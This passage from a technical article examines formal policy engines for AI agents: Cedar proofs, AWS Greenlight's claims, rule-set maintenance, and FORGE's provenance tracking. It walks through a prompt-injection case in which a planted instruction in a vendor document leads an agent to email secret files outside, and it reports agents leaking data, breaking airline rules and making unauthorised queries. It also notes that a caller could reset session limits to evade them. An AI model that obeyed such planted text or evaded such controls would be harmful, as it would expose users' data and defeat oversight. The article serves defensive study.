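| Validator | 532 lines | 4,686 lines | 6,702 lines |
| Reading policy text | None | None | 4,114 lines |

The amount of proof varies greatly with the property. It takes only a few lines to prove that a matching prohibition always overrides any permission. The team's most involved proof, that a validated policy never produces a type error, accounts for most of the 4,686 lines. The team proved nothing about the code that reads policy text, partly because it was unclear what to prove.

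Work on the proofs revealed four bugs, all in the validator. One of them made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The random tests had missed this bug and would probably have kept missing it, because they were extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

The random tests found 21 other bugs. They ran for six hours a day on each property, usually with millions of generated inputs. In one case the model and the Rust code gave different lengths for the same text, because one counted bytes and the other counted characters. The team decided that this difference would also confuse policy authors, so it removed the feature. Another bug was in an outside package for reading internet addresses, which the team eventually replaced with its own code.

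Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. The most worrying was a mistake in how the Rust engine evaluated `in`, which policies use to test group membership. The theorems hold for the model, but this bug was in the code that makes the decisions, so Cedar's engine, although thoroughly checked, is not fully proved.

Proving properties of policies takes people much less work than proving properties of code. This is the clearest advantage of policies over software in the evidence. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote more than three lines of proof for each line of their model. Someone who wants to compare two versions of a Cedar policy writes no proof, because the solver compares them in a fraction of a second.

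A solver can check Cedar policies more because of what the language leaves out than because of its notation. A Python check with four comparisons and no loops would translate into the same formula as the refund policy. But a programmer could later add a database query to the Python check, which the solver couldn't handle. Cedar has no way to express such a query.

Automated reasoning can also help with ordinary code without proving it correct. UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents* reports AWS's claim that its Project C2, which combines language models with automated reasoning, found more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source programs. Finding these bugs is useful, but it doesn't show how many remain.

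### Claims of certainty for AWS Greenlight

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service for agents that combines many of these methods. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how it works. Greenlight denies an agent all tools and network destinations until a team allows them. A language model drafts policies from the company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before the team accepts a change, it can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. An engine outside the agent enforces the approved policies.

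AWS's existing policy engine for agents could already convert plain-language rules into Cedar, according to the company's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). Greenlight's main additions are drafting rules from company records and searching for violations before deployment.

Garman said at the launch that mathematical logic rules out both misinterpretation and any breach of a specified rule, ITWeb reports. In its launch post, which TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes, AWS promises that agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

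The second half of Garman's sentence is defensible if every action goes through the engine and the facts are right, but the first half isn't. Companies state their rules in ordinary language, and a language model helps turn them into formal ones. Rules get misinterpreted at that step, before any proof begins. The NOMOS compiler misread the airline's rule about basic economy tickets, and a solver would have confirmed that the engine correctly enforced the misread rule.

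Garman also argued that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, assuming that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Errors do accumulate, but a policy engine removes only those that break a rule. If an agent books a customer on the wrong one of two permitted flights, the engine lets the booking through.

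Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president in charge of its AI services and automated reasoning group, was more careful. He says in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* that a proof holds only for the policies and system that the customer has specified and modelled. He calls safety a shared responsibility, in which AWS supplies the service and customers choose the rules, and describes Greenlight as one tool among several. AWS had made a similar admission in June about a related service that checks language models' answers against a policy. Its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the quality of the results "depends on how well a policy is defined". Oracle, which promotes its own formal checks, also tells customers that verifying an action against a policy doesn't prove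 the model or the whole agent correct.

These statements describe the method accurately and are hard to reconcile with Garman's. A customer who heard only the keynote could reasonably conclude that AWS had proved its agents safe.

Drafting rules from past behaviour deserves particular caution. Garman presented it as a way to catch "nuances that were never written down". A language model similarly justified the limit of 50 search results in Mondl and colleagues' medical policy by pointing to past requests. A valid proof that an agent never exceeds that limit wouldn't show whether the limit is right.

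Bice used chess to explain the difference between instructions and rules, as he also did in InfoCom's *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026). In chess, the game itself determines how a piece may move. Chess suits proofs unusually well because its rules are complete and all the players agree on them. His example from business was an airline's rule never to leave a passenger stranded. To put this into a policy, the airline would first have to define "stranded", perhaps as having no confirmed seat within 24 hours. The engine could then block the agent from cancelling a booking before the passenger has another one, and a solver could prove that no permitted call does this. But if a storm cancels the flight, the passenger is stranded unless the agent acts. A policy engine can only refuse actions, so an agent that did nothing would comply with the policy and still leave the passenger stranded.

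## Maintaining large rule sets

The refund rule is short enough that a manager can read it and a solver can check it in a fraction of a second. But a company that keeps adding tools, products and exceptions may end up with thousands of rules, many written by people who have since left. Policies for agents are too new to provide evidence about maintaining rule sets that large, so the evidence comes from older systems, mainly from a program that configured computers in the 1980s and from the firewalls of large companies.

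### XCON's 6,200 rules

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers made up of many separately ordered parts. Its program XCON took a customer's order, added missing parts, replaced wrong ones, and drew diagrams of where everything went. *Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) describes a typical rule. It applies when XCON is assigning power supplies, a certain kind of module is already in the cabinet, there is room for a power supply, and none is available. XCON then finds one with the right voltage and frequency and adds it to the order.

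An early version had 772 rules. By 1987 there were 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. That makes about 3,100 changed rules a year, or 12 every working day. Each changed rule could in principle interact with any other, and the number of pairs among *n* rules is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2 = 6,200 × 6,199 / 2 ≈ 19.2 million

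The early version had about 298,000 pairs of rules, so eight times as many rules meant 65 times as many possible interactions. The rules in most pairs never affected each other, because a rule about power supplies and a rule about memory boards usually apply at different stages. But before changing a rule, a developer had to work out which other rules mattered.

XCON still configured computers satisfactorily, but it was hard to change, in large part because of its language, OPS5. An OPS5 program repeatedly looks for rules whose conditions hold and carries out one of them, which may make the conditions of other rules true. If several rules are ready at once, a built-in strategy picks one. Configuring a computer involves many stages, but OPS5 has no direct way to specify their order. XCON's developers therefore added conditions about the current stage to the rules, and over the years they used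 various tricks to make rules run in the right order. They also wrote rules that each served several situations, so a developer who later wanted to change one couldn't be sure what it was originally for.

DEC designed a new language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. Neumann describes three additions:

- Developers could group rules with a common purpose into a "problem space", which corresponds to one part of the job.
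- They could give each problem space a standard method, such as proposing possible steps, eliminating unsuitable ones, carrying out the rest and reviewing the result. RIME then supplied the rules that kept these steps in order.
- Templates limited the forms a rule could take, so that developers could no longer each invent their own tricks.

Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while DEC was still rewriting XCON, too early to know how maintainable the new version would remain. Three later accounts discuss the maintenance problem more than RIME's effect on it, and none gives a figure for the work RIME saved. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" that led DEC to develop RIME. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, mention the "ever growing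 team" looking after XCON. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, report that DEC's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so the company divided the rules into modules and let people specialise.

### Why an access policy is different

XCON's rules built a configuration step by step, and each step changed the data that later rules read. Its worst problem was getting rules to fire in the right order. That problem can't arise within a single Cedar decision, because Cedar's access policies only determine whether to allow a request. They have no side effects, and their order doesn't affect the result.

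XCON's other problems don't depend on OPS5. A Cedar policy can remain in use after everyone who remembers its purpose has left, and a simple policy language doesn't slow changes to a company's products and rules. Bench-Capon and Coenen studied an application much closer to an agent's policy, the rules for deciding compensation claims by employees of British Coal, the state mining company. Each year there were up to 20 court judgments in the company's own cases and another five from elsewhere, up to 20 new regulations, 10 technical instructions and 15 policy decisions. British Coal expected another 30 changes in the knowledge its clerks used, for instance when doctors accepted that a substance could cause dermatitis. The total was up to 100 changes a year, nearly two a week, although many were minor.

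Bench-Capon and Coenen argue that legal systems are harder to maintain than a system that diagnoses faults in a machine, because a new law can make existing rules wrong overnight. People can usually extend a diagnostic system without invalidating its existing rules. They suggest that companies were reluctant to pay for legal systems mostly because nobody could promise to keep them up to date. An agent's refund policy has the same problem, since the shop can change its terms at any time.

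### What firewall studies found

A firewall is even closer to a policy engine, because it compares each attempted network connection with a list of rules and allows or blocks it. In 2004, Wool, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, published what he believed to be the first quantitative study of real corporate rule sets. It covered 37 firewalls made by Check Point, according to Wang's slides on *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*. Wool looked for 12 kinds of misconfiguration that would let in more traffic than a typical company's security policy allows. He compared the errors with the firewall's operating system, its software version and a measure of the rule set's complexity, according to OpenNET's summary.

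Many of the rule sets broke well-established security guidelines, and the more complex ones had more errors. Two years later, Wool concluded in a mailing-list post that people can't cope with the complexity of big configurations, and advised readers to "keep your config small if you want it to be secure".

A larger follow-up study used a complexity measure that worked for firewalls from two vendors. Wool describes its sample of more than 80 Check Point and Cisco rule sets in *How to Determine Your Firewall Rule Set Complexity*. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) reports that firewalls were still poorly configured and that more complex rule sets still tended to have more errors. In the first study, from 2004, newer versions of the software had fewer errors, but in the follow-up they didn't, so companies couldn't count on better products to solve the problem.

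Neither sample was random. The rule sets in the first study came from organisations that had paid for an outside audit, and Wool acknowledges they may have been worse than average. Those in the larger sample came from companies using a firewall-analysis product. Wool also co-founded AlgoSec, which sells firewall-management software, so he has a commercial interest in the finding that people can't manage firewalls unaided.

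The correlation has a simpler possible explanation than people getting lost in complexity. Suppose each rule has a 1% chance of containing a serious error, however large the rule set is. The chance of at least one error is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% for 10 rules and 87% for 200. Larger rule sets would have more errors even if every rule were equally easy to write. This matters for deciding what to fix, because splitting a rule set into smaller ones helps only if size itself causes mistakes. It's little comfort to the firewall's owner, though, since an attacker needs only one hole.

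Size is also a crude measure. The poster *Towards Quantification of Firewall Policy Complexity* suggests that people may find a policy complex because it has many rules, has conflicting rules, or lacks structure. Conflicts are especially awkward in firewalls because the first matching rule commonly decides. If a rule that allows all traffic from a branch office comes before one that blocks its guest network, the second rule has no effect. Cedar would apply the prohibition in either order. Cedar policies of the same size would therefore probably cause less trouble than the firewall results suggest, but nobody has counted errors in a comparable sample of Cedar policies.

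### Permissions that nobody removes

Large policies tend to grow because people notice missing permissions and rarely notice excess ones. This happens even under default deny, as in SELinux, a Linux security system that refuses any access its policy doesn't allow. When SELinux blocks a program that an administrator needs, a tool called `audit2allow` can turn the logged refusals into rules that allow the same actions. The program then works, but the new rules may also allow actions it never needed. If the program later stops using a file, no error prompts anyone to remove the rule that allowed access to it.

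Permissions for cloud services accumulate for the same reason. Developers ask for more access when a job fails, but unused access causes no problems until somebody steals the account. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can list permissions that nobody has used for a chosen period. Such a list can help with an agent's tools too, but an unused permission may still be needed. The shop might use its tool for correcting tax records only once a year.

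SELinux also lets authors set a limit on later additions. A `neverallow` statement lists accesses that no rule may grant:

```
neverallow refund_agent approval_records:file write;
```

A policy can state that a shop's refund agent must not be able to write to the approval records. If somebody later adds a rule that allows this, the policy compiler reports an error. The statement doesn't block anything while the system runs. Like a regression test, it preserves a decision that a future author might not know about, but it covers every rule in the policy instead of a few sample requests.

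### Dividing the rules up

Software teams divide large programs into modules so that a programmer can change one part without reading the rest. DEC did the same with XCON. Wool similarly recommends installing a separate firewall for a new part of the network instead of adding more rules to a central one. If 6,200 rules fell into 62 independent groups of 100, only about 307,000 pairs could interact, 1.6% of the original number.

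Whether the groups are independent depends on the language. Putting Cedar policies in separate files doesn't make them independent, because a prohibition in one file overrides permits in all the others. A team could require each file to mention only its own tools, and a simple program could enforce this because a Cedar policy states at the top which actions it covers. Even if each decision then depended on only one file, two departments' tools could still do harm when used one after the other, as with the shop's store credit and cash payouts.

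Templates help when many rules differ only in a name or a number. If forty branches of the shop have refund rules that differ only in the manager, one template with a slot for the manager replaces forty copies, and editing the template updates every branch's rule. Programmers get the same benefit from a function with a parameter.

Yen and colleagues used another idea from programming in their system, CLASP. A rule names the operation it triggers, such as "display the car's status", and separate methods describe how to do it in each situation. A reader can tell what the rule is for without studying the methods. Each operation also states how to choose among its methods, so developers no longer depend on a hidden strategy to make that choice. Yen and colleagues illustrate the benefits with a simple example, which doesn't show how the approach would work on thousands of rules.

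For rules that come from written documents, Bench-Capon and Coenen recommend keeping the structure of the source. British law once gave a certain pension to people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. Another section defined pensionable age as 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert might combine the two into one convenient rule:

> Pay the pension to men born before 5 July 1883 and women born before 5 July 1888.

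The rule identifies the right people, but it no longer mentions pensionable age. If Parliament changed the definition of that age, a maintainer searching for rules that depended on it would miss this one. Two separate rules, each linked to its section, would avoid the problem. NOMOS keeps such a link by storing the original sentence with every rule, but a rule may also depend on a clause it isn't linked to, as with the misread rule about basic economy tickets.

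Bratley and others object that a useful system also needs expertise in interpreting vague laws, and that adding this expertise will destroy the match between rules and text. Bench-Capon and Coenen reply that in large administrations the expertise is written down as guidance for clerks, and can form a separate set of rules. This is convincing for British Coal, but less so for a small shop whose manager decides unusual refunds from experience.

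A restricted language can help as well. In 1993, Wright and colleagues described PROSE, a system at AT&T that configured telephone equipment, some of which changed nearly as fast as DEC's computers. It kept all its product knowledge in C-Classic, a language without full "or" or "not". The language's consistency checks often flagged contradictions before anyone ran the system, which Wright and colleagues compare to a compiler catching misused data types. Product experts could also follow the rules with a little help. One rule, for example, limits the circuit packs on a shelf because seven slots have to hold two kinds:

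signal packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs

Wright and colleagues say that C-Classic's lack of "or" and "not" caused them no major problems, although they could call C code for tests and calculations. They report that maintenance became cleaner and easier, but they did not measure it against XCON or an ordinary program.

### Finding redundant and conflicting rules

In a large policy, some rules have no effect. If *P* is the whole policy and *p* is one rule in it, then *p* is redundant when removing it changes no decision:

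for every request *r*: decision(*P*, *r*) = decision(*P* without *p*, *r*)

Suppose the shop permits refunds up to $200 within 30 days, and an older policy permits refunds up to $100 within 14 days. The older policy is redundant because the newer one covers all its cases. But if the shop later lowers the newer policy's limit to $50, the older one will still allow refunds up to $100. Removing redundant permits therefore makes later edits more predictable. Before deleting one, the team should find out why it exists, because two departments may have granted the same permission for different reasons, and one may later withdraw it.

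In Cedar, an overlap between a permit and a prohibition is often intentional, as with TinyTodo's interns. But if prohibitions cover every request that a permit allows, the permit has no effect and somebody has probably made a mistake.

Bench-Capon and Coenen describe a subtler kind of inconsistency, which they call a soft inconsistency. Suppose one rule states that every order paid by gift card is refundable, and another that no such order is. These rules don't logically contradict each other, but together they imply that nobody ever pays by gift card, which the shop knows is false. A program can find this problem only if somebody tells it that gift-card orders exist. Bench-Capon and Coenen planned tools to find such inconsistencies, as well as duplicate and missing rules, though some of the tools existed only as rough specifications when they wrote.

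FORGE, a system for agents, can check Datalog rules for contradictions and redundancy, but Yu and colleagues note that its designers don't report how often these occur. Yu and colleagues' own engine handles one kind of conflict automatically. If two rules require contradictory statuses before the same τ²-bench tool may run, the engine detaches both rules from that tool when it loads them. The agent can then use the tool without either rule applying. A shop would probably prefer the engine to refuse every call to a refund tool until somebody resolved the conflict.

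Programmers have similar tools that find unused functions and code that can never run. These tools miss some cases and raise false alarms, because no program can decide such questions for all code. A solver can answer them exactly for policies written in a language like Cedar.

### Computing what an edit changes

Change-impact analysis finds every request that gets a different decision after an edit. Margrave, a tool from 2005 for XACML policies, does this by turning policies into decision diagrams. Suppose the shop raises its limit for refunds without approval from $200 to $250 and stops refunding gift cards:

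old = verified ∧ recent ∧ (amount ≤ 200 ∨ approved)

new = verified ∧ recent ∧ ¬gift card ∧ (amount ≤ 250 ∨ approved)

The method works like this:

1. List the conditions that either version uses. Margrave works with yes-or-no conditions, so the amount becomes two questions: is it at most $200, and is it at most $250? A constraint rules out the impossible case of an amount that is at most $200 but not at most $250.
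2. Turn each version into a diagram that asks one question at a time. The old rule's diagram asks whether the customer is verified. "No" leads straight to "block", and "yes" leads to the question about the order's age, and so on. Branches that continue identically share the same part of the diagram, which keeps it small.
3. Follow both diagrams together, giving the same answers to each. Every path now ends in a pair of decisions, such as "block before, allow after".
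4. Discard the paths on which both decisions are the same. The rest are the impact of the change.

The conditions allow 48 possible cases, of which five change. They reduce to three lines, all for verified customers with recent orders:

| Refund | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Above $200 and up to $250, not a gift card, no approval | Block | Allow |
| Gift card, up to $200 | Allow | Block |
| Gift card, above $200, with approval | Allow | Block |

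The owner can check this without reading either version of the policy. A comparison that stops at the first counterexample might show only the new $250 refunds, which the owner expected, and miss the other changes.

A list of changes doesn't include what should have changed but didn't. Suppose the author puts the gift-card condition in the wrong brackets, so that it applies only to refunds without approval. The third line would be missing from the table, and a reviewer could easily overlook that. To guard against this, the owner can also ask whether the new policy allows any gift-card refund. The tool would return an example of a gift-card refund that is allowed because it has approval.

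Large edits are harder to review. Reorganising a policy for hundreds of tools could change decisions in thousands of cases, which somebody would have to group into a readable list. Decision diagrams can also become very large when many conditions combine irregularly. A less detailed result may be enough for routine edits. Yu and colleagues report that the latest version of Progent, which enforces rules about agents' tool calls, uses an SMT solver to classify each update as narrowing or expanding the policy. A company could accept narrowing edits automatically and send the others to a manager. The shop's edit both narrows and expands the policy, so the manager would still want the table.

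Exact change-impact analysis lists every difference in behavior between two versions of a rule set. Of all the remedies here, it benefits most from the limits on policy languages. No tool can do the same for two arbitrary programs, because programs can loop and depend on outside data. Software teams approximate it by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. Exact analysis would also work for a Python check that obeyed the same limits as a policy language.

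### When a tool changes

An agent's policy can stop working even if no one edits it, because its rules refer to tools by name. If a programmer renames `issue_refund` to `create_refund`, a rule that uses the old name no longer applies to anything.

What happens next depends on how the author wrote the rule. If the only permit for refunds names the old tool, default deny blocks every call to the new one, and customers will soon complain. But suppose the shop permits the agent to use all its tools and has a separate prohibition on large refunds without approval. The prohibition no longer matches, the general permit does, and the agent can refund any amount. Changes to a tool's inputs cause similar problems:

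| Change to the refund tool | If the rule is a permit | If the rule is a prohibition beside a general permit | Does checking the policy against the new schema find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool gets a new name | All refunds blocked | All refunds allowed | Yes |
| The input `amount` becomes `total` | All refunds blocked | All refunds allowed | Yes |
| A new input, `goodwill_amount`, adds an extra payment | Extra payment unchecked | Extra payment unchecked | No |

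The second row follows because Cedar's engine ignores a policy that fails on a missing input. NOMOS's compiler checks its AgentDojo rules for missing inputs only when it compiles the policy. When the engine later reloads the rules, it repeats some of the other checks but not this one, so renaming an input after compilation could disable a rule without a warning.

A team can catch the first two changes by revalidating every policy whenever a tool's description changes, even if the policies themselves haven't. This works only if the schema comes from the current tool descriptions, as it does in AWS's service for agents. Typed programming languages offer the same protection.

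The new input is more dangerous because everything the policy mentions is still valid. The rule still limits `amount` to $200 while the agent pays out another $500 through `goodwill_amount`. Change-impact analysis also finds nothing, because the two policy versions are identical. Somebody has to read the tool's new description and recognise that the new input also pays out money. A company can force this review by refusing any call with an input that no policy author has approved, which extends default deny from tools to their inputs. Harmless additions, such as a field for a note to the customer, then also have to wait for approval.

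Outside suppliers may change their tools without notice, and monitoring can help detect when this breaks a rule. If a rule that used to block several calls a week now blocks none, either the agent has improved or the rule no longer matches anything. Monitoring won't reveal this for a rule that seldom blocks calls, so the team needs to test it from time to time with a request it should block.

### Two rules that block each other

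Adding a sensible rule can also make a tool unusable. Suppose the shop's agent can open an order with `open_order` and verify a customer by sending a code with `send_code`. The privacy team and the security team each write a precondition:

- The agent may open an order only after verifying the customer.
- The agent may send a code only after opening the order, so that the code goes to the phone number on record.

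Both rules would pass NOMOS's check for deadlocks, which examines each rule separately, but together they leave the agent unable to start. Each refusal includes an instruction that the other rule forbids the agent to follow.

Comparing every pair of rules would find this deadlock but miss one that involves three teams. A better method works out which tools the agent can ever reach:

1. Begin with the tools that have no preconditions.
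2. Mark every condition that those tools can make true, along with any that the customer can satisfy directly, such as confirming a change.
3. Add the tools whose preconditions are now all marked.
4. Repeat the last two steps until there is nothing to add.

Any tool left over is unusable. In the shop's case, both tools have an unmet precondition at the start, so the method never adds either. It finds circles of any length in at most as many rounds as there are tools. The teams could then break the circle by letting the agent send a code to a customer's registered number without opening the order.

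The method relies on a list of which tools can satisfy which conditions. NOMOS already has one for its single-rule check. A Cedar policy specifies when a tool may run but not what the tool does, so somebody would have to supply the list separately. The method also assumes that a condition stays true once the agent has met it. But in NOMOS, each change uses up a customer's confirmation, so two changes that depend on one confirmation could pass this test and still block an agent partway through its work.

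## Rules that depend on history, context and the task

A system can check the shop's refund rule using only the tool call and a few facts about the order and the customer. File permissions work the same way, since Pablo's right to read his homework doesn't depend on what he read an hour earlier. But an agent's email to an outside address may be harmless if the agent has seen only public documents, and a leak if it has just opened the payroll.

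Security engineers have dealt with a version of this problem before. In 1973, Bell and LaPadula described a system in which people and files have clearance levels. Nobody may read a file above their level or pass information to someone below it. Palumbo and colleagues wrote both rules in Datalog for an email agent, so the older ideas can be applied to agents.

Data is hard to trace through a language model because the model mixes its inputs. Tools that trace data through an ordinary program can follow one value from step to step. A language model reads its whole conversation before each action, and nobody can reliably tell which parts affected the result. Whoever writes a policy must either assume that every part did or find another reason to trust the action.

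### Tracing what influenced an email

FORGE, the tool that Palumbo and colleagues built, records an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results as events in a graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. This record of possible influence is called provenance. Before each action, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to collect every event that may have contributed to the action, then evaluates the policy on those events.

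In the example of the vendor's document with a planted instruction, the graph has seven events:

| Event | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message sets up the agent | |
| v1 | The user asks for a summary of the vendor's document | |
| v2 | The agent calls a tool to read the document | |
| v3 | The tool returns the document, including the planted instruction | Untrusted |
| v4 | The agent calls the tool again to read an internal file | |
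| v5 | The tool returns the file's secret contents | Sensitive |
| v6 | The agent tries to email an outside address | |

Two rules spread the first label through the graph:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. A similar pair of rules defines `HasSecret`. FORGE then works out its decision:

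1. v3 is untrusted input, so it is tainted. v5 is sensitive input, so it has a secret.
2. The vendor's document was in the conversation when the agent made its later calls, so v4, v5 and v6 are tainted too.
3. v6 also depends on v5, so it has a secret.
4. v6 goes to an outside address, so all three conditions of the rule against leaks hold, and FORGE blocks the email.

If the agent had never opened the internal file, v6 would have no secret and the email would go out, even if the planted instruction had caused it. But because the arrows show only that influence was possible, FORGE would block v6 even if the model had ignored the instruction and the user wanted an outside accountant to see both documents.

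In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent emailed secret merger plans to the attacker in all five attacks, despite an instruction in its prompt not to leak data. With FORGE, it leaked nothing, whether the policy was the rule above or the two clearance rules, and it still completed a harmless email task every time.

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that mediation is complete and the facts, including the arrows, are accurate. Both conditions depend on how developers connect FORGE to the agent. It intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries, but code that opens a network connection some other way bypasses it. An unnecessary arrow only makes FORGE stricter, but a missing one hides an influence. An arrow could be missing if a tool starts several tasks at once and FORGE makes a decision before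 it has recorded all their messages.

### How much legitimate work the rules block

Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo, using the older model GPT-4o. They ran the 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times each. In the results below, the agent also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
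|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A short list of tools for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE with a stricter information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The stricter policy comes from an earlier system, FIDES. This policy blocks any consequential action once the conversation contains untrusted content, so an agent that has read one outside email can do little afterwards. Palumbo and colleagues tested only the policy, with AgentDojo's ordinary agent. The 33.2% is therefore not a result for FIDES as a whole, which also hides some tool results from the model.

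Their own policy examines the details of each action. An agent that has read untrusted text can still send an email, but only if the recipient's address appears in the user's request or in a trusted record. The user must also have asked for that kind of action. A planted instruction can't satisfy this second condition, because the function that checks it reads only the user's original request.

Requests that describe a target without naming it need extra rules. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE finds that file in the listing and checks that it is the one the agent tries to delete. But if the agent deletes the right file and then lists the files again, the next largest passes the same check. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that refuses the deletion if any listing in the conversation shows a different largest file. They wrote no such rules for hotels.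 In three runs without the repeated request, an attacker got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris despite the user's price limit.

The actual attack success rate against FORGE was lower than the reported 0.9%. AgentDojo counted 43 attacks as successes, but FORGE had completely blocked 33 of them. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which never reached FORGE because it isn't a tool call.

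The lost utility is a bigger problem. The provenance policy refused something in 151 of the 485 harmless runs, and the agent completed only 36 of those. Yu and colleagues' rules had a similar effect on the Slack tasks. The short list of tools, which a language model chooses based on the user's request, was a less restrictive compromise. It let through about two more attacks in every hundred than FORGE did, but the agent completed eleven more harmless tasks in every hundred. The case for FORGE would be weaker still with a model that resists such attacks unaided, as both models in the aiAuthZ tests did.

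Results were better on τ²-bench, where there is no attacker and the rules are the company's own. Palumbo and colleagues tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and kept the written policy in the prompt throughout. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The airline gain came mainly from GPT-5.2, which rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell slightly. Yu and colleagues reported a much larger gain for an early version of FORGE, from 58% to 98% on six selected tasks.

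Enforcement mattered most where the agent tried to break a rule. Palumbo and colleagues grouped the results by task and model. In the 33 airline combinations where FORGE had refused at least one call, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while it stayed at 84.8% in the rest. The benchmark's scores also understate the benefit, because they depend mostly on the final state of the database. Without FORGE, agents looked up products before authenticating the customer in 17 retail trials, and 13 of these still received full marks.

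On τ²-bench, agents completed the task in most trials where FORGE refused something, including 52 of 68 in airline and 108 of 131 in retail. A τ²-bench customer can answer questions, so an agent that forgot to ask for confirmation can ask and try again. AgentDojo's users never reply, so if an agent is refused because an address wasn't in the user's request, replanning can't fix that. A strict policy should therefore prevent fewer tasks from being completed when someone is available to supply what its rules require.

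### Limits, approvals and required order

The shop's refund rule lets an agent pay $350 without approval by making two refunds of $175. Cedar can't prevent this using the calls alone, because it evaluates each request separately. As InfoQ (2026) points out, audits and automated reasoning rely on this separate evaluation, but many rules companies want for agents concern a sequence of actions.

AWS's answer is Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events. The engine records what happens in a session, which is a series of related requests under one identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes four main operators:

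| Operator | What it checks | Possible rule for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | A matching event happened within a given period | Refund only after looking up the order |
| `since within` | A condition has held since an earlier event | Use each approval only once |
| `count` | The number of matching events | Make at most three refunds an hour |
| `sum` | The total of some amount across events | Refund at most $200 in all |

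The shop could limit the total refunded on an order with a rule adapted from the examples in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long).
    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (t: Timepoint). where
      (formerly within 24h (
        Action::"IssueRefund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
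          input.amountCents: cents
        } && tp(t)))) == paid
    && paid > 20000
}
unless { context.managerApproved };
```

The sum includes the current request. The first refund of $175 goes through, and the second brings the total to $350, so the engine blocks it unless a manager has approved it. But this rule is much harder to read than the original refund rule, and a compliance officer would probably need a programmer's help to check it.

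It also stops working when the session ends. The software that calls the engine chooses the session's identifier, so it can reset the total by starting a new session. AWS warns that such limits won't stop a determined caller. No condition can look back further than 24 hours, so a customer who returns two days later could get another $175. The shop would do better to store the total refunded with the order and pass it to an ordinary Cedar rule as a fact. That makes the rule shorter and the limit permanent, but somebody has to write and test the code that keeps the total.

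Small differences in wording can have large effects. Suppose the shop wants at least a minute between refunds. A rule can enforce this by forbidding a refund if another one was completed in the past minute. If the author writes `request` instead of `response`, the rule also matches the refund that the engine is deciding on, and no refund ever goes through. Rules about approvals can go wrong because `count` counts events, not people, so a rule that requires two approvals will accept two from the same manager.

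Changing the rules is also more disruptive. When a team adds or edits a rule about earlier events, AWS ends every open session that uses such rules, and the next session starts with an empty history. This avoids judging old events by new rules, but an agent halfway through its work loses any approvals it had, and the spending counted against its limits resets to zero.

Testing gets harder for a more basic reason. A test of the original refund rule needs one request, while a test of a history rule needs a sequence. An agent with *m* tools can make *n* calls in

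*m*ⁿ

different orders, if it may use a tool more than once. Ten tools and six calls already give a million sequences, before anyone varies the amounts or the timing. Most rules mention only a few tools, so a tester can ignore many of these sequences, but the sixteen-case check that exposed the faulty refund rewrite has no equally small counterpart here.

FORGE handles order differently. Its language has no built-in notion of time, but its graph can establish that one event followed from another. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with a programming agent that may not publish code until every recent edit has passed a security scan run after that edit. The agent wrote a search function that passed the agent's own tests but was open to SQL injection. FORGE blocked it from publishing, so the agent ran the scanner, rewrote the function and scanned it again before publishing.

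The graph also helps when several agents work together, because an approval for one shouldn't cover another. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a system of five agents that look for drug side effects. The agent that queries a US government database needed a new approval each time another agent gave it work. Without FORGE, it made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, it made none, and the system still answered all 15 questions correctly.

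### One policy for each task or one for the company

A fixed policy has to allow everything the agent might legitimately need. Progent, another system for controlling agents' tool calls, can instead have a language model write a new policy for each task. The model reads the user's request, decides which tools and inputs the task needs, and updates the policy as the work proceeds. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy. If the user only wants to know their bank balance, the policy needn't allow any payments.

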